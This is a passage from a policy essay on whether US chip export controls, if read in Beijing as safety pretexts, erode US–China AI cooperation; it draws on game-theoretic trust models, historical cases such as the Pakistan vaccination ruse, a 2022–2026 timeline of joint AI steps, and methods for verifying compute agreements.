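The gap between *p* and *q* is a bigger problem for applying the theory to pretexts. A bluff is exposed when the state that threatened to act does nothing, but no comparable event reveals a state's motives. The Chinese ministries used nearly the same phrase for almost every American restriction from 2022 to 2026. If the phrase reflects what officials think, *p* might be 0.95 and *q* 0.9. The right-hand side then falls to 1.2, and Washington has almost no reputational reason to be honest, because Beijing would punish a true reason nearly as much as a false one.

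Sartori explains how a government loses belief, and Andrew Kydd's theory explains how much belief it needs. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, and more fully in a book of 2005, asks when states that mistrust each other can still cooperate. Trust, for Kydd, is the probability one side gives to the other's preferring to return cooperation rather than exploit it. A government that wants to cooperate will do so if its trust, *t*, satisfies

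*t* > *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* is what the rival loses by cooperating, rather than refusing, when its partner cheats, and *b* is what it gains by cooperating, rather than refusing, when its partner cooperates.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) uses payoffs that make the condition easy to check. A sincere player gets 2 if both sides cooperate, 1 if it refuses while the other cooperates, 0 if both refuse, and −1 if it cooperates while the other refuses. Both *a* and *b* are then 1, so the threshold is one half. At 60 per cent trust, cooperating is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 on average and refusing is worth 0.6, so the player cooperates. At 40 per cent, cooperating is worth 0.2 and refusing is worth 0.4, so the player refuses.

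A fall in trust from 60 to 40 per cent therefore ends cooperation, while a larger fall from 90 to 55 does not. A fall from 40 to 10 also changes nothing, because the player was already refusing. In the earlier example, a Beijing observer's estimate that Washington was sincere fell to 34 per cent after a chip restriction and to 11 per cent after Washington sold exemptions. Suppose that being cheated in an exchange of incident warnings would do little harm (*a* = 1) and that the exchange would bring a large benefit (*b* = 4). The threshold would be 20 per cent, so the observer would accept the exchange before the sale of exemptions but refuse it afterwards. If inspections of data centres had *a* = 4 and *b* = 1, the threshold would be 80 per cent. The observer would have refused them even before the sale, so the sale would not have caused the refusal.

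Kydd is optimistic that two sincere governments can repair trust by starting with a step small enough for a sincere side to risk, but valuable enough that an insincere side would rather cheat at once than keep pretending. Yoder and Haynes tested this at Purdue University on 321 people, almost all undergraduates, who played two rounds for money with random partners. They told players that the chance of a sincere partner was one third, one half or two thirds, and set the first-round stakes from a fifth to twice those of the second round.

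The mechanism worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Sincere players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves when the stakes were lowest and nearly 85 per cent when they were highest, so partners could infer more from a risky offer than from a safe one. But initial distrust was harder to overcome than the theory predicts. When the chance of a sincere partner was only one third, pairs of sincere players ended in conflict 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at medium stakes. If governments behave similarly, a well-designed first offer will often fail to repair a bad reputation. However, the students' distrust was based on a probability the experimenters gave them rather than on any past deception.

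### When governments use reputations

Most research on reputation in international politics is about resolve, a state's willingness to fight or carry out a threat. Resolve differs from honesty about motives, but both raise the question of whether governments carry a judgement of another state from one dispute to the next.

Some scholars think reputations seldom carry over. In *Reputation and international politics*, Mercer studied a series of crises before the First World War and concluded that a nation's reputation is not worth fighting for. Daryl Press argues that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests rather than by its record. Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain looked at American crises since the Second World War and found that the success of a threat did not depend on whether Washington had followed through on earlier ones. In *What American Credibility Myth?*,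 a reply to Pfundstein Chamberlain in War on the Rocks, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo say their own research supports the opposite conclusion.

Opinion has since moved towards Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's view. In *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), Robert Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Don Casler review a group of newer books. They describe a step towards consensus that reputation matters, and turn to when it matters most.

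Mercer's scepticism also offers Washington limited reassurance, because it rests on a finding from social psychology that people attribute conduct they dislike to the other side's character and conduct they welcome to its circumstances. An adversary that retreats therefore gains no reputation for weakness, since observers think it had no choice. By the same reasoning, rivals would treat an unwelcome restriction as evidence of bad character and give little credit for a later concession. The Fudan centre's reading of the H200 decision fits this pattern, since it saw a wish for advantage even in a looser control.

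A reputation may also attach to a leader and fade when that leader leaves office. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth ran two survey experiments, one abstract and one about a conflict between the United States and Iran. They found large reputations for countries and moderate ones for leaders. A leader's reputation mattered more when the leader had more influence over the decision. A new American president could therefore expect a predecessor's record to count somewhat less, but not to disappear. The reduction would be smaller for the chip controls, because Biden imposed them and Trump kept most of them.

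A reputation may also be specific to a subject. George Downs and Michael Jones argue that a state has several reputations, so a state that breaks its word on trade may still be trusted as a military ally. Washington's reputation on chip controls may still carry over to its AI safety proposals, though, because the two concern the same technology, often come from the same officials, and are both discussed in Chinese using the word *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security".

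Finally, experienced governments expect one another to have mixed motives. A foreign ministry that already assumes most official reasons leave something out learns little from another pretext, though one instance of honesty would not remove its distrust either.

### Evidence from treaty withdrawals

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) measures how governments treat a country that leaves a multilateral treaty they remain in. The data cover 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 treaties between 1945 and 2010. Because one exit tends to prompt others, Averell Schmidt used only the first exit from each treaty, which left 222 exits. Using difference-in-differences, the study compares how the remaining members' behaviour changed after the exit with how non-members' behaviour changed over the same years.

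In the seven years after an exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9 per cent fewer agreements with the state that had left (for example, about 23 instead of 25). Schmidt found no similar effect among non-members, although every government could see that the state had left. The drop was larger after exits that attracted more public attention.

Schmidt concludes that states learn mainly from what others do to them directly. This counts against the simplest idea of reputation, in which everyone who learns of an act draws the same lesson from it. If Schmidt is right, China would be the country most likely to hold the chip controls against Washington, and governments that only watched would react much less.

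The effect also varied by the treaty's subject. When a state left a human rights or environmental treaty, the other members suffered little direct material loss but still ratified fewer agreements with it in the same field, probably because they resented the broken commitment. Only exits from security and economic treaties, which caused the others direct material losses, also reduced cooperation in other fields. If the comparison with AI restrictions holds, a false safety label would mostly harm safety talks, while the loss of the chips would do more to damage relations generally.

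The comparison is loose because a state that leaves a treaty withdraws a promise, whereas one that gives a false reason for a restriction may never have promised anything. The Chinese Commerce Ministry's complaint in November 2026, that Washington had departed from a consensus between the two presidents, is closer to what Schmidt studied than an accusation of pretext is. Ratifications also include many agreements that demand little of their members, so an 8 per cent fall in ratifications is weak evidence of how likely two rivals are to reach one demanding agreement.

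### The sham vaccination campaign in Pakistan

The best-measured case of a pretext damaging later cooperation comes from public health. In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was hiding in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a local doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to vaccinate children against hepatitis B. The workers did not know that the purpose was to obtain DNA from children in the compound to confirm who lived there. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the ruse in July.

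The Pakistani Taliban used the news to step up a campaign against vaccines. They accused health workers of spying for the CIA and said that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. The ruse lent support to the spying charge but not to the sterilisation claim, which the Taliban had been making for years.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2021), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, estimated the effect on vaccination from a household survey of 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer had seen the vaccination card. Most parents who accept the polio vaccine do so in a baby's first three months. The researchers therefore compared children born after the disclosure with children who were already old enough by then that their parents would have decided, and left out those in between.

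They also compared districts by the share of the vote that a coalition of Islamist parties close to the Taliban had won in 2008. Parents in districts where the coalition was strong were more likely to hear the propaganda and to believe it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

effect = change in high-support districts − change in low-support districts

Anything that altered vaccination equally across Pakistan, such as a national shortage, drops out of the subtraction.

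Vaccination fell by 23 to 39 per cent in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support, relative to those at the 10th. Each additional standard deviation of support lowered the share of children with a first polio dose by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent. It was also associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district, roughly doubling the average. Attacks on vaccinators don't explain the fall, because they began in July 2012, when the last children in the sample were being born, and the number of vaccination drives changed similarly in districts with high and low support.

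The subtraction would also hide any loss of trust that was the same everywhere, so the study can't measure the ruse's total effect. But that shared loss was probably small. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann show in a plain-language summary that vaccination stayed stable in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support.

Exposing the pretext seems to have done most of its harm where people already distrusted the state and somebody was ready to exploit the news. Vaccination fell further in districts where more people got their news from religious leaders or relatives than from the mainstream media, even though the mainstream media had covered the ruse well. Polio vaccination also fell about three percentage points further for girls than for boys, which fits the sterilisation rumour better than the spying charge.

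The CIA's doctor gave hepatitis B vaccine in one city, but parents elsewhere refused polio, measles and diphtheria vaccines from workers who had nothing to do with him. In the high-support districts, parents also became less likely to take sick children to formal doctors. The effect weakened among children born after mid-2012, when vaccinators began enlisting religious leaders to endorse the vaccines. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann contrast this with studies of medical abuse elsewhere, in which distrust lasted for generations.

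A ministry can have specialists examine a draft agreement and can insist on changes, whereas these parents couldn't test a vaccine or question the CIA. Ministries also expect rivals to spy, so discovering a ruse would shock them less. On the other hand, thousands of parents decided separately, and most of the distrustful ones affected only their own children. In a government, one suspicious agency may be able to block an agreement for the whole country.

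Another difference is that the US Defense Secretary confirmed in January 2012 that Afridi had worked with the CIA, while nobody has produced comparable proof that safety was a cover for the chip controls. The use of UN weapons inspectors in Iraq for spying is a closer parallel for governments, because a government had to decide whether to let the inspectors back in.

The way distrust spread is the part of the Pakistan case that carries over best. People who learned that one health campaign had a hidden purpose became suspicious of honest campaigns that resembled it, and a hostile group with a ready audience made the suspicion worse. Chinese state newspapers could likewise worsen suspicion if a pretext about AI safety were exposed. A fall of 23 to 39 per cent in vaccination can't be converted into a fall in the chance of a treaty, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over.

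### The Western embargo and nuclear arms control

The Cold War shows how cooperation fares when a restriction is openly hostile and its target has little reason to feel deceived. From 1950 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated an embargo on strategic technology through CoCom, a committee in Paris. The embargo kept weapons, nuclear equipment and many civilian goods with military uses, including advanced computers and machine tools, from the Soviet bloc and, for much of that time, from China. The committee met in private, but its purpose was public. In the Battle Act of 1951, the US Congress said it wanted to impede the military operations of countries that threatened American security.

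The superpowers reached their main nuclear agreements while this embargo was in force. They signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987 and the START I treaty in 1991. In 1988 their scientists even measured each other's nuclear test explosions.

Trade disputes did not stop the talks either. In January 1975 Moscow abandoned a trade agreement with Washington after Congress had tied it to freer emigration from the Soviet Union, but the two governments kept negotiating over missiles and signed SALT II in 1979. In 1987 Americans learned that a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba had broken the embargo by selling the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. That December the two governments signed the INF Treaty, which let each inspect sites on the other's territory.

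An open technology embargo is therefore compatible with demanding safety agreements. The cooperation lost to the restriction itself, *K*₁ − *K*₂, was not large enough to rule them out, but it may still have been considerable. Nobody can observe how much the Soviet Union would have agreed to without the embargo, and the test ban came 13 years after CoCom began its work.

The superpowers also had unusually strong reasons to agree. Both had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, which raised the value of cooperation (*b* in Kydd's condition). From the 1960s, satellites let each side count the other's missile silos without permission, which reduced the harm from trusting a side that cheated (*a*). Both changes meant that an agreement required less trust. Neither government has had a comparable scare over AI, and satellites can't show what a data centre is being used to train.

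The CoCom embargo had no false stated purpose, so it isn't evidence of how a pretext would have affected later agreements. The nearest Cold War evidence is START I, which Moscow signed even though American talk of "strategic stability" also served American interests.

Arms control and the CoCom embargo also dealt largely with different objects, so Soviet negotiators could accept a limit on missiles without addressing the sale of American computers. An AI agreement might have to count the same chips that the United States refuses to sell, which would give a Chinese official reading a proposal for a chip register a reason to think of the export controls.

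## Checking the estimate against US–China cooperation since 2022

If a perceived pretext reduces cooperation, the effect should be visible since 2022, because Chinese ministries have disputed the stated reasons for almost every American restriction in that period. After each restriction, the two governments should have agreed to less or taken longer to agree. Kydd's condition also implies that low trust should stop inspections long before it stops an exchange of warnings, since a government loses less if its rival cheats on warnings than on inspections.

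A rough scale helps to compare what the governments agreed to:

1. talks, in which officials discuss the risks of AI;
2. a joint statement, in which both governments endorse the same words but take on no enforceable duty;
3. a communication channel, meaning a standing line for a particular kind of emergency;
4. a binding limit on what each side may build or do;
5. a verified limit, which each side can check.

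The table pairs nine American actions with the next joint steps on AI. Two of the nine were not restrictions. In April 2026 a House committee approved export control bills that were not yet law, and in September 2026 US agencies accused Chinese developers of distillation.

| Date | American action | What followed | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Chip controls | Call to action on military AI, after four months | Joint statement |
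| 17 October 2023 | First extension | Bletchley Declaration, after 15 days; agreement to hold government talks, after 29 days; two UN resolutions in 2024 | Joint statement |
| 28 October 2024 | Limits on American investment in Chinese AI | Statement on human control of nuclear weapons, after 19 days | Joint statement |
| 2 December 2024 | Second extension | No official AI talks | None |
| 13 January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | No official AI talks | None |
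| April 2026 | Committee vote on export control bills | Agreement in mid-May to restart talks | Talks |
| 12 June 2026 | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Preparations for the talks went on | None |
| September 2026 | Accusations of distillation | First dialogue, after about ten days; agreement on an incident channel that week | Communication channel |
| 16 November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Meeting of the two presidents in Shenzhen, after three days | Talks |

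No cooperation has gone beyond the third level, and the governments have reached that level only by agreeing to set up a channel. But the level of cooperation rose over the four years while restrictions accumulated, the opposite of what the simplest prediction implies.

### Statements signed and refused, 2023–2025

In February 2023, the United States and China were among more than 60 countries that endorsed a call in The Hague for responsible military use of AI. The text was vague enough that a government could sign it without changing any programme.

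The AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, on 1 and 2 November 2023, was a better test because it came so soon after the first extension of the chip controls. China's Commerce Ministry had just accused Washington of "unilateral bullying". Beijing still sent a vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, and signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. China had no part in the second day's arrangement for governments to test models before release, but the British hosts had kept that day for a smaller group of like-minded countries, so its absence is weak evidence of what it would have accepted.

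Two weeks after Bletchley, Biden and Xi met in California and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which led to the Geneva meeting of May 2024. The UN General Assembly also adopted two resolutions on AI without a vote. In March 2024 it adopted a US draft on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese draft on helping poorer countries build AI skills. The United States supported the Chinese draft even though it called for a non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase that Beijing could quote against the chip controls. The resolutions are not binding and do not cover military AI.

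China's refusals in this period did not closely follow new restrictions. It attended the ministerial session of the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, and in September it declined to endorse a more detailed text on military AI, also in Seoul. These came seven and eleven months after the last large extension of the chip controls. Yet in February 2025, four weeks after the Diffusion Rule, China signed the declaration of the AI summit in Paris, which the United States and Britain refused to sign.

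The Diffusion Rule was the broadest of the American restrictions, and China's Commerce Ministry had condemned it for interfering in other countries' trade. If anger at a restriction made Beijing unwilling to sign statements about AI, it would be expected to refuse the Paris declaration, but it signed. However, the declaration was attractive to China because Washington had rejected it, so China's signature is poor evidence of willingness to make a deal with the Americans.

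### The gap after Geneva

The two governments held no official talks on AI between 14 May 2024 and 20 September 2026. This 28-month gap is the best evidence in the record for the view that restrictions damage cooperation. Washington issued two of its largest packages of restrictions in that period, and neither led to any joint step on AI within a year.

The dates fit less well on a closer look. The gap had already lasted more than six months when the first of those packages came in December 2024. The two presidents also issued their statement on nuclear weapons during the gap, so Beijing was willing to agree on something about AI without a second round of talks. And for sixteen of the first 24 months, the US had an administration that, by Sullivan's account, had shown little interest in continuing the talks.

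Trump and Xi nominally ended the gap in talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to launch discussions between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The commitment was limited, and the think tank CSIS noted in *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* that neither government's account of the meeting explicitly mentioned the growing competition over technology. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) was more positive and credited the summit with a more pragmatic approach to AI.

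The order that cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models came a month later. The letter behind it explained almost nothing, which gave Beijing an obvious excuse to withdraw. But in late July, officials were still planning to meet before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

### The dialogue and the incident channel of September 2026

On 4 September, Reuters reported that the US and China were preparing to discuss AI safety risks in the middle of the month. According to *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (Chen, 2026), these would be the first official talks devoted only to AI in Trump's second term. American agencies then made their distillation accusation and China's ministries replied angrily, but the talks went ahead.

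The talks took place in New York on 20 September, as part of a round of trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The official Chinese report, *China, US have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges* (2026), covered AI in a single sentence at the end. Bessent said the talks had focused on trade and AI and had been successful, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026).

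The summit in Washington followed four days later, and the two governments issued nearly identical texts. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, they had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and had agreed to set up a channel for incidents. The Chinese State Council's version, which appears in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differs in two small ways. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council promised it "in November 2026". The White House also called the technology "super intelligence", a term Trump prefers, while the Chinese text kept "AI", although Yonhap reports that the leaders had agreed to use Trump's term.

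Such a close match suggests that officials negotiated the wording line by line and reached a real agreement. The agreement was very short, though, and its sentence on the channel doesn't define an incident, name the offices at either end or give a date for opening the line. The US–Soviet hotline memorandum of June 1963 specified the equipment and the cable route, and that line was working by the end of August.

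Even when a line exists, one side may not answer it. China declined the Pentagon's request for a call with its defence minister in February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. The governments also addressed this problem at the Washington summit, where they agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told the agency that the emphasis on working-level contacts suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable.

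None of this limited what either country could build. According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also notes that the leaders reached no formal AI agreement, and that American officials had announced plans for the incident line before the two presidents met.

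The September case is the strongest evidence in the table against a large effect. The accusation was recent and directly about AI models, and Beijing passed up an easy chance to cancel. But the accusation may not have greatly surprised Chinese readers, and so may not have lowered their trust much. According to Asia Times (2026), state media and commentators had expected Washington to tighten its controls further even as it sought talks.

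### What the two governments say they agreed in Shenzhen

The Commerce Department announced the remote-access rule on Monday 16 November, China's ministries condemned it on Tuesday, and the rule took effect on Thursday 19 November, the day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. Beijing had threatened countermeasures but did not cancel the meeting or, judging by its own published account, spoil it.

Newspapers reported afterwards that the presidents had agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI. The source was Bessent, who described the agreement in a television interview the next day. His wording varied, as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then spoke of "major military actions", and later of launching a "major military operation".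 A rule about any military decision would cover the software that picks out targets or steers a drone, but one limited to launching major operations would not apply to most military uses of AI.

The Chinese account contains no such agreement. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". This is one president's appeal, and it doesn't mention weapons. The text uses the word "agreed" for an action plan on "strategic stability", but not for Xi's statement on AI.

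A fuller version appeared the next morning in Guangming Online's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). It added that Trump had called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. It also referred to the "security risks" of AI, where the earlier version had "safety risks". The most likely reason is that two translators chose different English words for *anquan*, which means both. An American official's idea of what Xi wanted to discuss could therefore depend on which version they read.

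On the day Bessent spoke, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026). But more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the military agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Trump said only that the two countries needed some "joint guardrails".

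Bessent may have described a real verbal understanding between the leaders. Xi has called for human control of AI so often that agreeing to it in general terms would have required no concession from him. But Bessent also wanted to present the trip as a success, and Beijing didn't record the promise he described in November, whereas in September both governments published the same sentences. Until Beijing confirms the promise, the Shenzhen meeting counts as talks, and the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons remains the firmest thing the two countries have said together about military AI.

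It is also unclear what happened to the second dialogue. Yonhap took the White House's promise of an exchange by November to refer to the Shenzhen meeting. If Yonhap was right, the Chinese account of that exchange contains one sentence on AI, and neither Chinese version mentions the incident channel.

The tone was still warm. Two days after the meeting, Chinese observers said positive signals from Washington could create more room for engagement, according to Shen and Wang's (2026) Global Times article, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who were less sure and expected the new chip curbs, among other things, to test the relationship.

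Xi may have referred to the curbs indirectly. He said in Shenzhen that good relations depended on concrete action to carry out what the two presidents had agreed. Two days earlier, his Commerce Ministry had accused Washington of departing from those agreements.

Bessent told the interviewer that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, but he also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A Chinese official who suspected that Americans use safety to justify a lead would have found support for that suspicion in the interview.

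### Other explanations

The rise and fall of cooperation since 2022 has several possible causes besides the restrictions, and some of them fit the dates better.

Taiwan is the clearest cause of suspended talks, because Beijing has named it. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island, China suspended its climate talks with Washington and cancelled several military talks. In July 2024 it suspended arms control talks, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The chip controls have not led to a similar suspension. Xi agreed to resume the climate talks in November 2022, five weeks after the first controls. Taiwan may also account for part of the gap after Geneva, since China suspended the arms control talks two months into it and arms control is a related subject. In the Shenzhen account, Xi warns Trump about Taiwan and says nothing directly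 about chips.

The trade truce could also explain the recovery in 2026. Under the agreement of November 2025, Washington delayed an export rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies until 10 November 2026, according to Fox Business' *White House unveils details of 'historic' trade agreement with China*. Six months into the truce, Trump and Xi agreed to restart the AI talks, and officials held them four months later. At the September summit, the leaders extended the truce by two months.

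The truce may have helped AI talks by giving Beijing relief from one restriction and by giving both governments something to lose if they quarrelled. The risk of loss probably mattered more in November, when China gained no relief on chips but still kept the meeting. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, and tariff cuts on some $30 billion of goods in each direction were still unfinished. Cancelling an AI dialogue over a chip rule would have put the Miami meeting and the tariff cuts at risk.

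The governments had also separated the issues they could agree on from those they could not. CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* describes their new Board of Trade as a body for "non-sensitive goods" that excludes chips, AI, Taiwan and export controls. This kind of separation lets an ordinary trade deal survive a new chip rule. It would do less to protect an AI agreement, because AI is one of the excluded issues.

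The balance of capability changed as well. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and they pointed to the AI partnerships China signed with 28 countries in July 2026. But in August, Trump said the United States was ahead "by a lot" (IANS, *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump*, 2026). Each side may have been more willing to talk because it thought it was negotiating from strength. Neither claim explains much alone, since governments say such things in most years.

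More important, AI became more dangerous. Between Geneva and New York, developers produced models that could find and exploit software flaws, and swarms of agents that attacked targets nobody had chosen. In Kydd's terms, this raised the benefit of cooperating, *b*, so the governments needed less trust than before. The table could therefore show cooperation growing even if restrictions were damaging trust in those years.

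Judging by its dates, the gap in talks after Geneva was largely due to a change of president. That change explains less about 2026, when the same president who had let the talks lapse agreed to revive them.

### American reluctance to accept limits

Any agreement needs both governments' consent, and Washington has not been willing to accept much. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (Common Dreams). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents this rejection as one of the themes of his speech.

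Trump took the same line with Xi. At their September summit, he resisted new curbs on AI while Xi urged safeguards, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Mills quotes Trump as saying he intends to leave American regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, a news report on the summit, says Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity. In Shenzhen, he warned that rules could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

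Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries moving apart at that summer's international meetings, shortly before they came together in Washington. The two trends are compatible because the Trump administration says it objects to giving power to an international body, and a private line between two governments does not do that.

Xi's appeals don't prove that China would accept a limit. He could call for strict human control knowing that Trump would refuse, and look responsible without China giving anything up. An American offer of a binding limit would have tested whether he meant it, but Washington doesn't seem to have made one.

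Some American advisers, including MacCarthy and Schonander, wanted the new dialogue to remain a modest exchange of technical practices, without negotiation or discussion of export controls. The September agreement looks much like what they recommended. A low place on the scale can therefore result from a choice to aim low, without any distrust.

This makes the level that the two governments reached a poor measure of Chinese trust. In a simple model,

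level reached = the lower of (highest level Washington accepts, highest level Beijing accepts)

Suppose the most Washington will accept is a communication channel (level 3). If the chip controls had lowered the most Beijing would accept from a verified limit (level 5) to a binding one (level 4), the two governments would still have agreed on a channel, and the loss would have been invisible. If the controls had lowered Beijing's maximum from level 4 to level 2, the governments would have stopped at a joint statement. The agreement of September 2026 therefore shows that Beijing was willing to go at least as far as level 3, but not how much further it would have gone without the restrictions.

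### How much nine cases can show

The record does rule out the strongest version of the fear, that a government which suspects a pretext will refuse all dealings with its rival on AI. Chinese officials had accused Washington of giving false or inflated reasons for its restrictions since October 2022, yet they later signed at Bletchley, supported an American resolution at the UN, issued the nuclear statement, restarted the talks and agreed to an incident channel. A new restriction also doesn't automatically stop planned talks, as it did not stop the meetings of September and November 2026.

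A meeting held soon after a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction did not harm cooperation. Bletchley, the summits in California and Lima, and the Shenzhen meeting were all scheduled before the restrictions that preceded them. When China attends three days after a new rule, it shows only that China did not think the rule was worth cancelling a summit over. The rule may still have made Chinese officials less willing to make concessions at the meeting. An upcoming summit can also affect when a restriction is published, because agencies may hurry to issue it beforehand in case their president trades it away.

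The number of cases is also far too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Five of the nine actions in the table were followed by a new joint step within two months. Suppose, with invented figures, that any two months had a 60 per cent chance of bringing such a step if restrictions did no harm, and a 40 per cent chance if they did. Treating the cases as independent, the likelihood ratio is

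(0.6 ÷ 0.4)⁵ × (0.4 ÷ 0.6)⁴ = 1.5

An observer who began with even odds would end up 60 per cent sure that restrictions did no harm, which is too weak to count as a finding. The result also depends on which actions the table includes. It omits the halt to H20 chip sales in April 2025 and the additions to the Entity List that September, neither of which was followed by a joint step on AI within two months. If they are added, a joint step followed five of the eleven actions. The ratio falls to 0.67, and the same observer would be 60 per cent sure that restrictions did harm.

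The cases are also not independent. The same few officials took part in most of them, and the relationship between the two presidents can determine a whole year's results.

The record is even less informative about the effect of labels. Washington defended all these restrictions as security measures, sometimes also citing the dangers of AI, and never imposed a comparable chip control that it called purely competitive. Without such a case for comparison, we cannot estimate *K*₂ − *K*₃, the cooperation lost to the label alone. The closest comparison is the 2025 tariffs, which Washington did not justify by AI safety. China responded by restricting rare earth exports, a harsher response than it gave to most of the chip rules. This hints that Beijing responds to how much a measure hurts and to its own leverage, whatever the stated reason, but tariffs differ from chip controls in too many ways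 to be sure.

Kydd's narrower prediction fits the record somewhat better. The governments agreed to exchange warnings, which risks little, but not to allow inspections. He would expect this from two states with little trust in each other, though we would also see it if Washington had never wanted inspections.

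## Assessing the damage to verification

Suspicion of pretext may make a government less willing to accept verification, because it has to let its rival's people or equipment into places it would rather keep closed, and it may doubt the stated purpose of that access. The suspicion doesn't change what an inspection finds. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre gets the same number whatever Beijing thinks of Washington's motives. Verification lets a government rely less on its rival's promises, but it has to put more trust in the means of checking them.

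Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agreement is worth 10 to Beijing if Washington keeps it and −10 if Washington cheats. Beijing thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that Washington will keep it. Without checks, the agreement's expected value is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4, so Beijing refuses. If checks stop nine-tenths of cheating before it does harm, the expected value rises to 0.3 × 10 − 0.07 × 10 = 2.3, and Beijing can agree without trusting Washington any more than before.

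Suppose the monitoring equipment comes from the United States, and Beijing sees a 5 per cent chance that it hides a means of spying or sabotage that would cause a loss of 60. The expected loss of 3 reduces the value to −0.7, and Beijing refuses again. A belief that Washington has used safety as a cover before would raise Beijing's estimate above 5 per cent and lower the value further.

### How an AI agreement could be checked

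*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules on work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. One such rule might require developers to test a large model for its usefulness to weapon-makers before releasing it widely. The inspecting side would have to establish that the declared models and outputs came from the declared process and have the properties the agreement requires, that known data centres did nothing else, and that nobody has a hidden one. The system is about as strong as its weakest check, because a cheat will choose whichever is easiest to fool.

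Much of the work of verifying known data centres is accounting for chip time. A centre with 10,000 chips has 21.6 million chip-hours available in 90 days. If inspectors can confirm that declared work used 20.5 million of them, 1.1 million remain, too few for a forbidden training run that needs 5 million. To confirm the declared work, inspectors could rerun samples of it and compare the results. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which they call "a tall order".

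The table gives Baker and colleagues' six methods, with physical inspection added, from the point of view of the country under inspection.

| Method | What it could show | What the inspected country must trust | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips | Where the chips are | The inspectors | Available now |
| Security features inside chips | Which code a chip ran, or where it is | The chip's designer and manufacturer | Simple versions are common; secure ones need more research |
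| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The tap, unless both sides can examine it | Needs design and manufacture |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Whether declared work accounts for all the computing | The sensors and the place where samples are run again | Needs design and manufacture |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations of any kind | Whoever receives the reports | Nearly ready |
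| Interviews with staff | Violations of any kind | The interviewers | Nearly ready |
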